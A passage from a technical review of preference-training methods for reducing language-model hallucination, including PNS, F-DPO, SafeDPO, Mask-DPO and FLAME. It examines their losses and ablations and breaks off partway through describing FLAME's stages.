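A model told to make mistakes may make obvious ones. Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, addressed this by training a generator specifically to produce convincing wrong solutions to mathematics problems, which they call Plausible Negative Samples (PNS). They first trained a reward model to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. They then used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B with an unusual reward:

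$$r_{\text{PNS}}(y) = \begin{cases} 1 + \lambda_r\, q(y) + \lambda_c\, c(y) & \text{if the answer is wrong} \\ \lambda_c\, c(y) & \text{if the answer is right} \\ -1 & \text{if the format is invalid} \end{cases}$$

The first two cases apply only to solutions in a valid format. The reward model's score $q(y)$ and a judge model's rating of the reasoning $c(y)$ both range from 0 to 1, and the two $\lambda$ values are their weights. If both weights were 0.5, a wrong solution with scores of 0.9 and 0.8 would receive 1.85, while a correct solution with the same scores would receive 0.4. The penalty for invalid formats prevents the generator from making a solution count as wrong by leaving out the final answer.

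In one example, the reward model scored a PNS solution at 3.34, the correct solution at 3.21, and an ordinary sampled error at −3.13. These scores confirm that the training worked as intended, but they are not independent evidence of plausibility, because the generator was trained to score well on that same reward model.

An automated classification of the errors is more informative for factual text. Ordinary sampled errors mostly involved faulty logic, while PNS errors were mostly false facts, theorems or definitions within otherwise coherent reasoning. PNS errors are therefore more like the errors in a hallucinated biography than ordinary sampled errors are.

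Di and colleagues then used DPO with different kinds of negatives to train three models that had already been through reinforcement learning on mathematics. The table gives simple averages over seven benchmarks, calculated from the published scores. The paper's own averages are lower because they are the sum of the seven scores divided by eight.

| Source of rejected solutions | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
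|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 45.1 | 36.7 | 28.0 |
| Ordinary sampled errors | 44.4 | 32.3 | 27.4 |
| Generator trained with a judge model's ratings | 44.2 | 36.6 | 25.7 |
| PNS | 45.6 | 37.4 | 28.3 |

PNS was the only source of negatives that improved all three models, but the gains were 0.3 to 0.6 points, well short of the 2.03% in the paper's abstract. Differences that small might not recur in another training run. The losses from other negatives were larger, including a drop of more than four points when the 3B model was trained with ordinary sampled errors.

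The method would be harder to apply to factual text, because it depends on a final answer that a program can check. A generator of false biographies would need an automatic fact-checker instead, and the generator could earn a high reward by writing true statements that the checker wrongly rejects.

### Learning the style instead of the facts

Corrupted answers should be plausible and also worded like the correct ones. Typically, one model writes all the corrupted answers in a dataset, while the correct ones come from elsewhere. If the corrupting model tends to use phrasing that the correct answers lack, DPO can lower its loss by making that phrasing less likely, even if the trained model's answers become no more accurate.

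The DPO loss shows how this could weaken factual learning. Since the log-probability of a response is a sum over tokens, the difference inside $\sigma$ has one part from wording and another from facts. Suppose $\beta$ is 1 and changes in wording alone bring the difference to 2.773. The gradient weight then falls from 0.50 to 0.06, as in the earlier Sydney example. Training now pushes against the false date with less than an eighth of the initial weight, even if the model still assigns it the same probability as the true one. F-DPO adds a margin that keeps the weight high for longer, but the weight still applies to both wording and facts.

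F-DPO's prompt may create a shortcut based on tone, because it requires the corrupted answer, but not the correct one, to sound confident. If the false answers sound more certain, training could discourage a confident tone in true and false statements alike. That would be the opposite of the human bias towards assertive answers, but it would not make the model better at distinguishing its correct answers from its incorrect ones.

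Several studies have found related shortcuts. In *WorldPM* (2025), a model of human preferences learned from data in which the chosen response was usually longer. Very early in training, its accuracy was 82% on pairs with a longer chosen response and only 57% on pairs with a shorter one. Accuracy on the second group then rose slowly, so the model learned to use length first and took much longer to learn the exceptions.

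*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) examines DPO on pairs whose chosen and rejected responses came from different models. A simple classifier could tell chosen from rejected responses using only stylistic features. One was a formatting marker before the final answer, which indicated which model wrote the response more than how good the response was. Training on a dataset with little difference in length, where the chosen response was longer in 55% of pairs, still gave disappointing performance. The researchers consider this consistent with a style shortcut, although the poor results could have other causes.

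In some datasets, style may account for nearly all of what a model can learn. *Style over Substance* (2026) analysed human preferences between machine-written descriptions of people's emotions and found almost no signal left after removing the effect of style. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that reward models and judge models preferred structured responses 89.5% of the time in controlled comparisons, and traced such preferences partly to training data.

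These studies make the shortcut plausible for corrupted answers, but none trained a model on corrupted factual text. In a direct test, the corrupting model would also paraphrase the correct answers without changing any facts, so that both answers in each pair shared its style. If the trained model became just as truthful, the original gains could not have come from style alone. Matching length, as Chen and colleagues did for their sampled pairs, removes one cue but leaves phrasing and tone. *SFAD* instead varies the style of the correct answers, which makes any single style a less reliable sign of truth.

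### Synthetic errors against sampled ones

Researchers working with other kinds of data disagree about whether negatives should come from the model being trained. *On-policy* responses are sampled from that model, while *off-policy* responses come from another source, such as a corrupting model. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, argue for on-policy data in systems that describe images. The Canberra pair illustrates their objection to injected errors, which is that training makes the inserted mistake less likely but does not identify the model's own mistakes or do much to reduce them.

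Their comparison of published methods fits this argument. LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open vision-language model, hallucinated in 34.7% of its image descriptions on a benchmark called AMBER. Two methods based on injected errors, POVID and HALVA, reduced this only to 34.3% and 32.2%. RLAIF-V, which took both responses in each pair from the model, reduced it to 16.2%. The methods also differed in their training data, sources of feedback and other details, so the gap can't be attributed to the negatives alone.

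Yang and colleagues ran a controlled experiment on the chosen responses. In their method, OPA-DPO, GPT-4V corrects the model's descriptions, and supervised fine-tuning then makes the corrected text more familiar to the model before DPO begins. The hallucination rate after DPO was 11.6% with the fine-tuning step and 22.6% without it. The rejected responses came from the model in both cases, so this result cannot show that synthetic negatives are worse.

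Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Long Listening Thoughts*, tested that question more directly for a model that answers questions about audio recordings. A separate text model wrote false reasoning based on misheard details, with instructions to keep the length and format of the correct reasoning. For comparison, the researchers collected wrong answers from Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the model they were training. The table shows accuracy on three audio benchmarks:

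| Training and source of errors | MMAU | MMAR | MMSU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, sampled | 72.9 | 58.3 | 64.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, synthetic | 74.6 | 60.2 | 63.3 |
| Fine-tuning then DPO, sampled | 77.9 | 63.7 | 65.8 |
| Fine-tuning then DPO, synthetic | 78.2 | 63.7 | 66.0 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that synthetic errors are generally more effective than sampled ones. But the two practically tied under DPO, and under fine-tuning alone each won on at least one benchmark. The synthetic method had a clearer advantage in quantity. From 50,000 questions, it yielded 31,400 usable examples of an error followed by a correction, while one round of sampling yielded 4,100. A second round added 4,300, but 1,800 of them were for questions the first round had already covered.

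They also measured how familiar each kind of error was to the model. Before training, the model gave the tokens in its own wrong answers a geometric mean probability of about 46%, compared with 8% for those in synthetic ones. After fine-tuning on correct reasoning in the same format, the figures were 20% and 14%. The synthetic errors were therefore more familiar to the model by the time of DPO, which may partly explain why the two sources performed so similarly. However, most tokens in a false answer are ordinary words, so the average is weak evidence of whether the model would make that particular error.

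The two studies also have different aims. Kim and colleagues want a dataset that works for many models, so they see it as a weakness that sampled errors reflect the failures of just one. Yang and colleagues want the data to contain those failures because they are trying to correct a particular model.

In both settings, the model can consult an image or a recording, so the results apply most readily to text that must agree with a supplied document. They are weaker evidence about questions a model answers from memory, where a false statement may come from a mistaken association instead of a misread source.

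Corrupting correct answers probably also produces more hallucinated responses than sampling does for short factual questions, especially with strong models that seldom make mistakes. Chaduvula and colleagues measured a 7.2% hallucination rate for Qwen2.5-14B before training. At that rate, sampling one answer to each of 50,000 questions would yield about 3,600 hallucinated responses, while a corrupting model could produce one for every correct answer. The difference in quantity matters less for long texts such as FactTune's biographies, where errors are common.

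More data does not always help. When Chaduvula and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B on half of their dataset, its hallucination rate was 1.2%, the same as with the full set in that experiment. If a model keeps naming Sydney as Australia's capital, a few pairs that reject Sydney in favour of Canberra may help more than thousands of pairs with altered dates. Sampling from the model would quickly produce the false answer, but if the model never gives the right one, the chosen response has to come from another source.

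## How the training loss uses factuality labels

F-DPO uses factuality labels at two points. Before training, it swaps the two responses in any pair where the chosen one is false and the rejected one is true. During training, it adds a margin to the loss for every pair that contrasts a true answer with a false one, so that these pairs influence the model for longer. Mask-DPO, an earlier method, labels each sentence and leaves some sentences out of the loss.

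### Swapping pairs and adding a margin

Chaduvula and colleagues give each response a label $h$, which is 0 if the response is factual and 1 if it is hallucinated. They then subtract the chosen response's label from the rejected one's:

$$\Delta h = h_l - h_w$$

A result of −1 means the chosen response is hallucinated and the rejected one is factual. F-DPO then swaps the two responses and their labels, which changes the result to +1. All other pairs keep their order.

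The loss itself depends on how far training has separated the two responses:

$$m = \log \rho(y_w) - \log \rho(y_l)$$

As in the DPO loss, $\rho(y)$ is the model's probability for a response divided by the reference model's. The separation $m$ starts at 0 and grows as the chosen response becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. Standard DPO minimises $-\log \sigma(\beta m)$, averaged over the pairs. F-DPO first subtracts a margin from $m$:

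$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{F-DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(m - \lambda\,\Delta h)\big)\Big]$$

The positive number $\lambda$ sets the size of the margin, and Chaduvula and colleagues use 100 for their main results. If both responses have the same label, $\Delta h$ is 0 and the loss equals the DPO loss.

| Original chosen response | Original rejected response | Swap? | Loss |
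|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | Factual | No | Standard DPO |
| Factual | Hallucinated | No | DPO with the margin |
| Hallucinated | Factual | Yes | DPO with the margin |
| Hallucinated | Hallucinated | No | Standard DPO |

In the Australian example, the annotator chose the Sydney sentence, so $h_w$ is 1, $h_l$ is 0 and $\Delta h$ is −1. After the swap, "Canberra." is the chosen response and the pair receives the margin. If the response the annotator rejected had named Melbourne instead of Canberra, both labels would be 1, and F-DPO would train the model to prefer Sydney to Melbourne.

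The full algorithm is short:

1. Start the model in training as a copy of the reference model.
2. Go through the dataset once, calculate $\Delta h$ for each pair, and swap the pairs where it is −1.
3. Draw a small batch of pairs and recalculate $\Delta h$, which is now always 0 or 1.
4. Calculate $m$ for each pair and subtract $\lambda\,\Delta h$.
5. Average the loss over the batch, update the model's weights, and return to step 3.

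F-DPO adapts *SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a method for preventing harmful answers. *SafeDPO* swaps the responses in a pair according to a safety label and adds a similar margin. It places the margin outside $\beta$, so its main setting ($\beta = 0.1$, margin 10) is equivalent to F-DPO with $\lambda = 100$ at the same $\beta$. It also discards pairs in which both responses are unsafe, whereas F-DPO keeps pairs in which both are hallucinated.

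SafeDPO's swap follows from requiring that unsafe responses have zero probability, which means a safe response must always beat an unsafe one, whichever the annotator preferred. The margin is not derived this way, and *BSO* (2026), another paper on safety training, describes it as a heuristic. Kim and colleagues prove that the margin does not change the optimal solution, since unsafe responses already have zero probability there. Their proof assumes that training discards pairs with two unsafe responses, so it does not directly cover F-DPO. It also does not show where a training run of limited length will stop, which depends on the gradient.

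### Why the push hardly fades

The margin is a constant, so it does not change the direction of an update. For one pair, the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\underbrace{\sigma\big(\beta(\lambda\,\Delta h - m)\big)}_{\text{weight}}\,\Big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\Big]$$

The bracketed term is the same as in DPO, so F-DPO cannot focus training on the specific words that make an answer false. It changes only how strongly and for how long the pair as a whole affects the model.

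Chaduvula and colleagues report $\lambda$ but not $\beta$. The following figures assume a $\beta$ of 0.1, the value in SafeDPO, and a $\lambda$ of 100:

| Separation $m$ | DPO weight | F-DPO weight | DPO loss | F-DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.99995 | 0.693 | 10.00 |
| 25 | 0.076 | 0.999 | 0.079 | 7.50 |
| 50 | 0.007 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 5.01 |
| 100 | 0.00005 | 0.50 | 0.00005 | 0.693 |
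| 150 | 0.0000003 | 0.007 | 0.0000003 | 0.007 |

The margin doubles the pair's weight at the start of training and has a larger effect later. At a separation of 50, DPO has almost stopped learning from the pair, while F-DPO still gives it 99% of the maximum weight. F-DPO's weight falls to DPO's starting weight only at a separation of 100.

The F-DPO loss is nearly linear in $m$ over most of this range. When $m$ is well below $\lambda$, the loss is approximately $\beta(\lambda - m)$, or $10 - 0.1m$ with these values. Each further unit of separation lowers the loss by about 0.1, whether the model only slightly prefers the true answer or already prefers it overwhelmingly. A smaller $\beta$ would weaken this effect considerably. With $\beta = 0.01$, the starting weight would be 0.73 instead of almost 1.

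Long answers can reach a separation of 50 through small changes in the probability of each token. If both responses have 100 tokens, and training multiplies the probability of each chosen token by 1.28 on average and divides that of each rejected token by the same factor, the separation is about 50.

Short answers are different because raising the preferred answer's probability can add little to the separation. In the Canberra pair, the reference model gives "Canberra." a probability of 0.10, and raising that to 1 would add only 2.3. For the separation to reach 100, the probability of the Sydney sentence would still have to fall from 0.02 to roughly $10^{-44}$. The pair would therefore keep almost its full weight throughout any realistic training run, and most of the remaining push could only make the rejected sentence less probable. If the push continues after the model has learned the answer,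 it may also affect the model's confidence.

The margin also changes the balance between pairs. At the start of training, F-DPO doubles the weight of only the 20,000 pairs that contrast a factual answer with a hallucinated one. These pairs are 44% of the dataset but have 62% of the total weight at the start, and they would have 87% if every pair reached a separation of 20. The style preferences in the other 25,000 pairs would then have much less influence. This change in balance matters more than the initial doubling because the training algorithm, AdamW, rescales updates according to the recent size of the gradients, so doubling every pair's weight would have little effect.

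Kim and colleagues warn that very large margins can harm a model. Such margins keep the weight near 1, so training resembles "unlikelihood" training, which lowers the probability of unwanted text at a constant strength and can degrade a model's writing. In their experiments, a margin of 50 reduced helpfulness, and they recommend values from 0 to 10. If $\beta$ is 0.1, F-DPO's setting is at the top of that range.

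Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), as *Suan* (2026) describes it, changes the DPO loss to limit the separation between preferred and rejected answers, so that the model does not overfit its preference data. F-DPO instead encourages a large separation, which makes a wrong factuality label more harmful. If the judge mistakenly labelled Canberra false and Sydney true, the pair would push the model towards Sydney at nearly full weight.

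### What the ablations show

An ablation removes or changes one part of a method to measure its contribution. Chaduvula and colleagues trained five models with and without the swap and the margin. The table gives the percentage of answers that their judge model counted as hallucinated:

| Model | Standard DPO | Swap only | Margin only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8.0 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
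| Qwen3-8B | 30.2 | 28.0 | 15.0 | 8.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 23.8 | 17.6 | 15.0 | 8.2 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 29.0 | 26.0 | 23.4 | 15.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 9.2 | 6.4 | 8.8 | 6.8 |
| Average | 20.0 | 16.3 | 13.1 | 7.9 |

The swap and the margin each helped every model, and combining them worked best for all except Gemma, where the swap alone did slightly better. The paper says adding the swap to the margin helped four models, but its table shows an improvement in all five. The margin-only results for Qwen3-8B and Qwen2-7B are identical on all three published measures, so one row may be a copying error.

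Besides strengthening correctly ordered pairs, the "margin only" version effectively deletes misordered ones, if the code follows the published formula. Without the swap, $\Delta h$ is −1 for a pair whose chosen response is the false one, so subtracting $\lambda\,\Delta h$ adds 100 to the separation. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the pair's starting weight falls to 0.00005. Some of the improvement over standard DPO may therefore come from ignoring bad labels, and the further improvement with the swap comes from using the misordered pairs.

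The SafeDPO experiments separate these effects more clearly. DPO trained only on pairs with a safe chosen response gave harmless answers 50.5% of the time, and adding a margin of 10 raised this to 62.1%. Full SafeDPO, which also uses the swapped pairs, reached 97.2%. Swapping improved safety much more than the margin did, whereas Chaduvula and colleagues regard the margin as the main source of improvement in factuality. F-DPO may depend less on swapped pairs because its synthetic negatives already provide many correctly ordered contrasts.

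Chaduvula and colleagues tested values of $\lambda$, which sets the strength of the margin, from 0 to 100. The separation between chosen and rejected responses increased with $\lambda$ in every model. Because the loss directly rewards separation, this increase doesn't show that the models became more truthful. Better evidence is that Qwen2.5-14B's factuality score and win rate against standard DPO also rose. Chaduvula and colleagues say that values above 100 bring diminishing returns, but they tested none.

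Training Qwen2.5-14B on a quarter of the dataset instead of all of it lowered its factuality score from 8.86 to 8.40 out of 10. Chaduvula and colleagues call this comparable performance, but the hallucination rate roughly quadrupled, from 1.2% to 5.0%. An average score can hide such an increase when most answers are good and a few are seriously wrong.

The last ablation removed the 10,000 pairs in which both responses were hallucinated:

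| Model | Factuality, with pairs | Factuality, without | Hallucination rate, with pairs | Hallucination rate, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8.84 | 8.96 | 0.8% | 2.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.90 | 7.78 | 8.4% | 9.2% |
| Qwen2-7B | 7.60 | 8.12 | 8.2% | 6.2% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 7.00 | 7.12 | 15.4% | 17.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 8.26 | 8.34 | 6.8% | 6.2% |

Chaduvula and colleagues conclude that keeping these pairs gives better absolute performance, citing the threefold difference in Qwen2.5-14B's hallucination rate. The results for the other models do not support such a general conclusion. Removing the pairs improved both the factuality score and the hallucination rate for Qwen2-7B and Gemma-2-9B, but worsened both for Qwen3-8B. For Qwen2.5-14B and LLaMA-3-8B, it improved the factuality score but raised the hallucination rate. The average hallucination rate across the five models was 7.9% with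 the pairs and 8.3% without them.

Several of these differences are small enough to be due to chance. All the rates in the table are multiples of 0.2%, which would fit a test set of 500 answers. If so, the threefold difference for Qwen2.5-14B is 4 hallucinated answers against 12. The same model's rate with the full dataset is 0.8% in the main results and 1.2% in the data-size test. Repeated runs of the smaller Llama-3.2-1B gave fairly stable results, but Chaduvula and colleagues did not repeat this ablation with different random seeds. Removing the pairs also made the dataset 22% smaller, so the comparison changes both the amount and the type of data.

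### Mask-DPO: training on selected sentences

F-DPO treats an answer with one false sentence the same as an answer that is entirely false. *Mask-DPO* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) addresses the case in which both responses mix true and false sentences. Standard DPO makes the whole chosen response more probable, including its errors, and the whole rejected response less probable, including its true statements. Mask-DPO excludes from the loss the false sentences in the chosen response and the true sentences in the rejected one.

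Gu and colleagues sampled several answers to each question from the model they were training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and used a second model, ANAH-v2, to label every sentence as correct or hallucinated. The answer with the highest share of correct sentences became the chosen response, and the one with the lowest share the rejected response. They dropped a pair if the chosen response had no correct sentence or the rejected one had no hallucinated sentence, since there would be nothing useful left to train on in that response.

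The objective replaces each response's full log-ratio with a sum over selected sentences:

$$M_w = \sum_{i:\,a_i = 0} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(s_i \mid x, s_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_i \mid x, s_{<i})}, \qquad M_l = \sum_{j:\,a_j = 1} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(s_j \mid x, s_{<j})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_j \mid x, s_{<j})}$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Mask-DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta M_w - \beta M_l\big)\Big]$$

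Here $s_i$ is a sentence, $s_{<i}$ is the text before it, and $a_i$ is the sentence's factuality label, 0 if correct and 1 if hallucinated. The first sum covers the chosen response and the second covers the rejected one.

The following invented example has three sentences in each response. The numbers are the log-ratios after some training, so a positive value means that a sentence has become more probable:

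| Response | Sentence | Label | Log-ratio | Used by Mask-DPO? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | Canberra is Australia's capital. | Correct | +2 | Yes |
| Chosen | Building began there in 1923. | Hallucinated | +3 | No |
| Chosen | The federal Parliament moved there in 1927. | Correct | +1 | Yes |
| Rejected | Sydney is Australia's capital. | Hallucinated | −1 | Yes |
| Rejected | It hosted the 2000 Summer Olympics. | Correct | −4 | No |
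| Rejected | The federal Parliament has met there since 1901. | Hallucinated | −1 | Yes |

Standard DPO uses all six sentences and gives a separation of $6 - (-6) = 12$. More than half of that comes from making the false building date more probable and the true statement about the Olympics less probable. Mask-DPO gives a separation of $3 - (-2) = 5$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the gradient weight is 0.23 under DPO and 0.38 under Mask-DPO, so the useful sentences also have more influence on the update under Mask-DPO.

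Mask-DPO leaves a masked sentence out of the loss but keeps it in the text. When the model trains on the true statement about 1927, the false date still precedes it, so the model learns to give the true statement after a false one. Training can also change a masked sentence's probability indirectly, because the same weights determine the probability of every sentence.

Gu and colleagues trained on 8,046 questions and tested on 177 others about different topics. They used both ANAH-v2 and FActScore as graders, and also ran FActScore on biographies of 183 people. The figures are percentages of sentences or facts judged correct:

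| Model | ANAH-v2, test questions | FActScore, test questions | FActScore, biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, before | 49.2 | 19.4 | 30.3 |
| With FactTune | 56.8 | 22.7 | 38.0 |
| With DPO, ANAH-v2 labels | 68.4 | 23.4 | Not reported |
| With Mask-DPO | 77.5 | 25.6 | 39.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, no extra training | 53.4 | 21.9 | 40.5 |

Comparing the DPO and Mask-DPO rows isolates the effect of the mask, which added 9.1 points according to ANAH-v2 but only 2.1 according to FActScore. ANAH-v2 also labelled the training data, so the larger gain may partly reflect learning to score well on ANAH-v2, a risk Gu and colleagues acknowledge. Still, both graders ranked the four versions of the 8B model in the same order, which suggests that the mask does improve factuality, though probably by less than 9.1 points.

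FactTune and the DPO version differ mainly in the source of their labels. That difference changed the score by 11.6 points under ANAH-v2, more than the mask did, but by only 0.8 points under FActScore.

Mask-DPO's higher score on biographies came with a loss of correct facts. The average number of incorrect facts fell from 31.6 to 15.2, but correct facts also fell, from 16.8 to 12.2. FactTune averaged 15.9 correct facts and 24.0 incorrect ones. The better choice might depend on whether a user cares more about avoiding errors or getting as many correct facts as possible.

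The source of the training answers also made a large difference. When Gu and colleagues sampled them from another model, InternLM2-7B, the ANAH-v2 score was 59.4%. When they gave Llama a reference document for writing the chosen responses but not the rejected ones, the score fell to 39.4%, below the untrained model's. The resulting model wrote about three times as many sentences as one trained with the usual method, and most were wrong. Perhaps it learned to give as much detail as it could with a document, even when it had none. Masking could not prevent this, because the chosen sentences could be correct and still contain facts the model did not know.

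Adding new topics helped more than adding questions about the same topics. The model scored 69.0% after training on one question for each of 2,682 topics, compared with 65.0% for three questions on each of 894 topics. Gu and colleagues suggest that a model stores topics in a kind of network and that training on one topic also improves its neighbours. They support this with a test that used Llama's own internal representations to measure the distance between topics. Training on the half of the topics closest to the test topics scored 4.5 points higher than training on the farther half. With representations from other models, the difference was less than one point.

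The Mask-DPO paper also argues that its training changes what the model knows, rather than only making good answers more frequent. Its evidence comes from sampling many answers and keeping the one that ANAH-v2 rated highest. With one answer, the trained model led the original by 22.9 points. The lead was 14.2 points with 32 answers and 13.1 with 256. The paper says the gap does not gradually converge, but it shrank by more than a third by 32 answers. This suggests that some of the improvement came from making the model more likely to give good answers it could already produce. The remaining gap is harder to interpret, because choosing the highest-rated of 256 answers also favours answers that ANAH-v2 overrated.

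Mask-DPO lowered accuracy on MATH, a test of competition mathematics, from 52.7% to 47.7%, but raised accuracy on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, from 26.8% to 31.8%.

### One label per response or one per sentence

A response-level label is enough when the two responses are nearly identical, as they can be in F-DPO's synthetic pairs, because most of the shared text cancels out in the loss. Sentence-level labels are more useful for answers sampled from a model, which usually differ in many places.

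Binary response labels become less informative as answers grow longer. If each sentence had a 90% chance of being correct, independently of the others, only 12% of 20-sentence answers would be free of errors. Both answers would contain at least one error in 77% of pairs. F-DPO would label both as hallucinated and apply no margin, even if one had a single error and the other had six. Mask-DPO would compare the shares of correct sentences and could learn from both responses.

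Labels on whole responses can cover faults that no single sentence contains. For example, F-DPO's judge may reject an answer because it omits a critical fact. Mask-DPO can make a correct sentence more likely or a false one less likely, but it has no sentence to train on when a fact is missing. The two methods may therefore suit different tasks. Neither paper compares them on the same data, so their published scores do not show which objective is better.

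Even a sentence can be too large a unit to label. "Canberra, where building began in 1923, is Australia's capital" has the wrong date but the right city. If it appears in a rejected response, Mask-DPO lowers the probability of the whole sentence, including the correct part. If it appears in a chosen response, the model learns nothing directly from the correct part. Gu and colleagues expect labels for clauses or phrases to work better, if a checker can supply them accurately.

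Gu and colleagues' comparison with SePO, a method that uses scores for individual tokens, illustrates that condition. SePO reached 58.5% on the ANAH-v2 test, compared with 68.4% for standard DPO. They suggest that the model supplying the scores performed poorly because it had not been trained on this task.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Under-Alignment*, propose APEFT, a method that trains on preferences about individual facts. They found that models trained with existing preference methods gained little factuality, or lost some, on datasets unlike their training data. APEFT improved results both on those datasets and on ones similar to the training data. Training on individual facts depends on accurate labels for each fact, and FActScore was much less reliable for individual facts than its averages suggested.

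## Learning from the model's own answers

A true answer can still be bad to train on if it contains facts the model has not learned. This may have happened when Gu and colleagues gave Llama a reference document for writing the chosen responses. One remedy is to have the model generate the training answers without a reference document. Later methods also generate new answers throughout training and score each one for accuracy.

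### True facts that make a model less accurate

Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, tested this problem on biographies. They had Llama-2 7B write ten biographies of each of 495 people from memory, and ten more with Wikipedia passages in the prompt. They then trained the model on these texts in different ways and measured its FActScore on 183 other people:

| Training | FActScore | Correct facts | Incorrect facts |
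|---|---|---|---|
| None, writing from memory | 39.1 | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| None, writing with passages | 55.4 | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| SFT on texts from memory | 37.9 | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| SFT on texts written with passages | 35.7 | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| DPO on texts from memory, ranked by FActScore | 41.6 | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| DPO preferring texts with passages to texts from memory | 23.5 | 12.7 | 34.9 |

The model in the last row was trained on the most accurate chosen responses but was by far the least accurate. It wrote about 48 facts per biography, compared with about 35 for the untrained model when it had passages to work from. It seems to have learned to write as if it had passages to draw details from, even when it had none.

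In the EVER experiment, by contrast, training on biographies written from retrieved passages made the model more accurate, so unfamiliar facts in the chosen responses are not always harmful. EVER started from a model that Meta had already tuned as an assistant, while Lin and colleagues started from a pretrained one, but neither study shows whether this explains the different results.

Lin and colleagues did not check which facts Llama already knew. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) varied the share of fine-tuning questions whose answers were new to the model. The model learned new facts more slowly than familiar ones, and its tendency to hallucinate rose linearly as it learned them.

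The same risk may apply to F-DPO, whose chosen responses come from an outside corpus. If the model does not know when building began in Canberra, the pair that contrasts 1913 with 1923 may teach it to state a year anyway. Chaduvula and colleagues did not measure this.

### Interference between new and old facts

A more recent explanation is that new facts disturb the model's memory of similar old ones. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, use "hallucination" narrowly to mean a wrong answer to a question that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning. They asked Qwen2.5-1.5B each question 20 times with different examples in the prompt, and counted a fact as known if the model was right every time and as unknown if it was never right.

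They then trained the model on 8,000 facts of each kind and tested it on known facts left out of training. Accuracy on these rose to 93% as the model learned the question format, then fell by about 15 percentage points as it learned the unknown facts. When they trained on known facts alone, accuracy did not fall.

To explain the loss, Kaplan and colleagues treat the model's memory as a table that links a vector for each subject to a vector for its answer. A training step on a new fact, with subject $j$ and answer $a$, changes the score of a possible answer $y$ for an old subject $h$ by approximately

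$$\delta_y(h) = \eta\,\langle u_y,\,u_a - \bar u\rangle\,\langle k_j,\,k_h\rangle$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $u_y$ and $u_a$ are answer vectors, and $\bar u$ is the average answer vector under the model's current prediction. The last factor measures the overlap between the two subjects' vectors, $k_j$ and $k_h$. If they do not overlap, the update does not affect the old fact. In the paper's example, the model learns that an invented city called Bergadena is in Greece. Because "Bergadena" resembles the names of real cities, the update also makes the model more likely to place Milan in Greece.

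The researchers tested this with invented places that had either city-like names or random codes such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". After a million new facts, accuracy on real cities had dropped by 39 points with the names and by at most 4 with the codes. With 10,000 facts, they also tried names that were partly code:

| Type of name | Similarity to real cities before training | Loss of accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
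| Random code | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Mostly code | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Partly code | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| City-like | 0.71 | 10.3 |

Every condition had the same number of facts, so a simple shortage of storage would not produce this pattern. The results are weaker evidence against the idea that fine-tuning teaches a model to guess. The model might learn to guess only about names that look like places, which would also explain why the codes do little harm.

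Interference also cannot explain most of the drop in factual accuracy in Lin and colleagues' biographies. Compared with SFT on texts written with passages, DPO led to biographies with about 11 more incorrect facts each, while the number of correct facts fell by less than one. Forgetting would mainly replace correct facts with wrong ones, so a tendency to supply unknown details fits these numbers better.

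Kaplan and colleagues' remedy is *self-distillation*, which penalises the model for moving away from an earlier copy of itself:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}}$$

The first term is the usual SFT loss. The second measures how far the model's next-token probabilities have moved from those of the frozen copy, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The researchers train for one pass on known facts, freeze a copy of the model, and then add the unknown facts. This cut the drop in accuracy from about 15 points to 2, while the model learned nearly as many new facts. Penalizing changes to the model's weights worked less well. In the invented-city test, accuracy still dropped by about 10 points unless the penalty was strong enough to impede learning.

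If a model does not need new facts, developers can train only its attention layers, which move information between words. In the main experiment, this left accuracy at 93.1% on held-out known facts and 1% on unknown facts. Both remedies also worked on 15,000 ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset, where accuracy on known facts fell 7.4 points from its peak with standard SFT, 1.7 with self-distillation and 0.9 with attention-only training.

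Mixing old facts into the training data is less effective. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) found that it only partly prevented the loss of earlier knowledge.

### FLAME: separating accuracy from helpfulness

FLAME applies the lesson of the biography experiment to a general assistant. Lin and colleagues started with Llama-2 70B and 3,200 instructions that people had answered. A model sorted the instructions by whether a good answer needed factual knowledge, as a history of coffee does and a story about a pig on the moon does not. The method then has two stages:

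1. **Demonstrations.** For the 1,013 factual instructions, FLAME replaces the human answers with ten answers from the pretrained model, which sees five similar instructions and their human answers as examples. The other 2,187 instructions keep their human answers. The model then goes through SFT.
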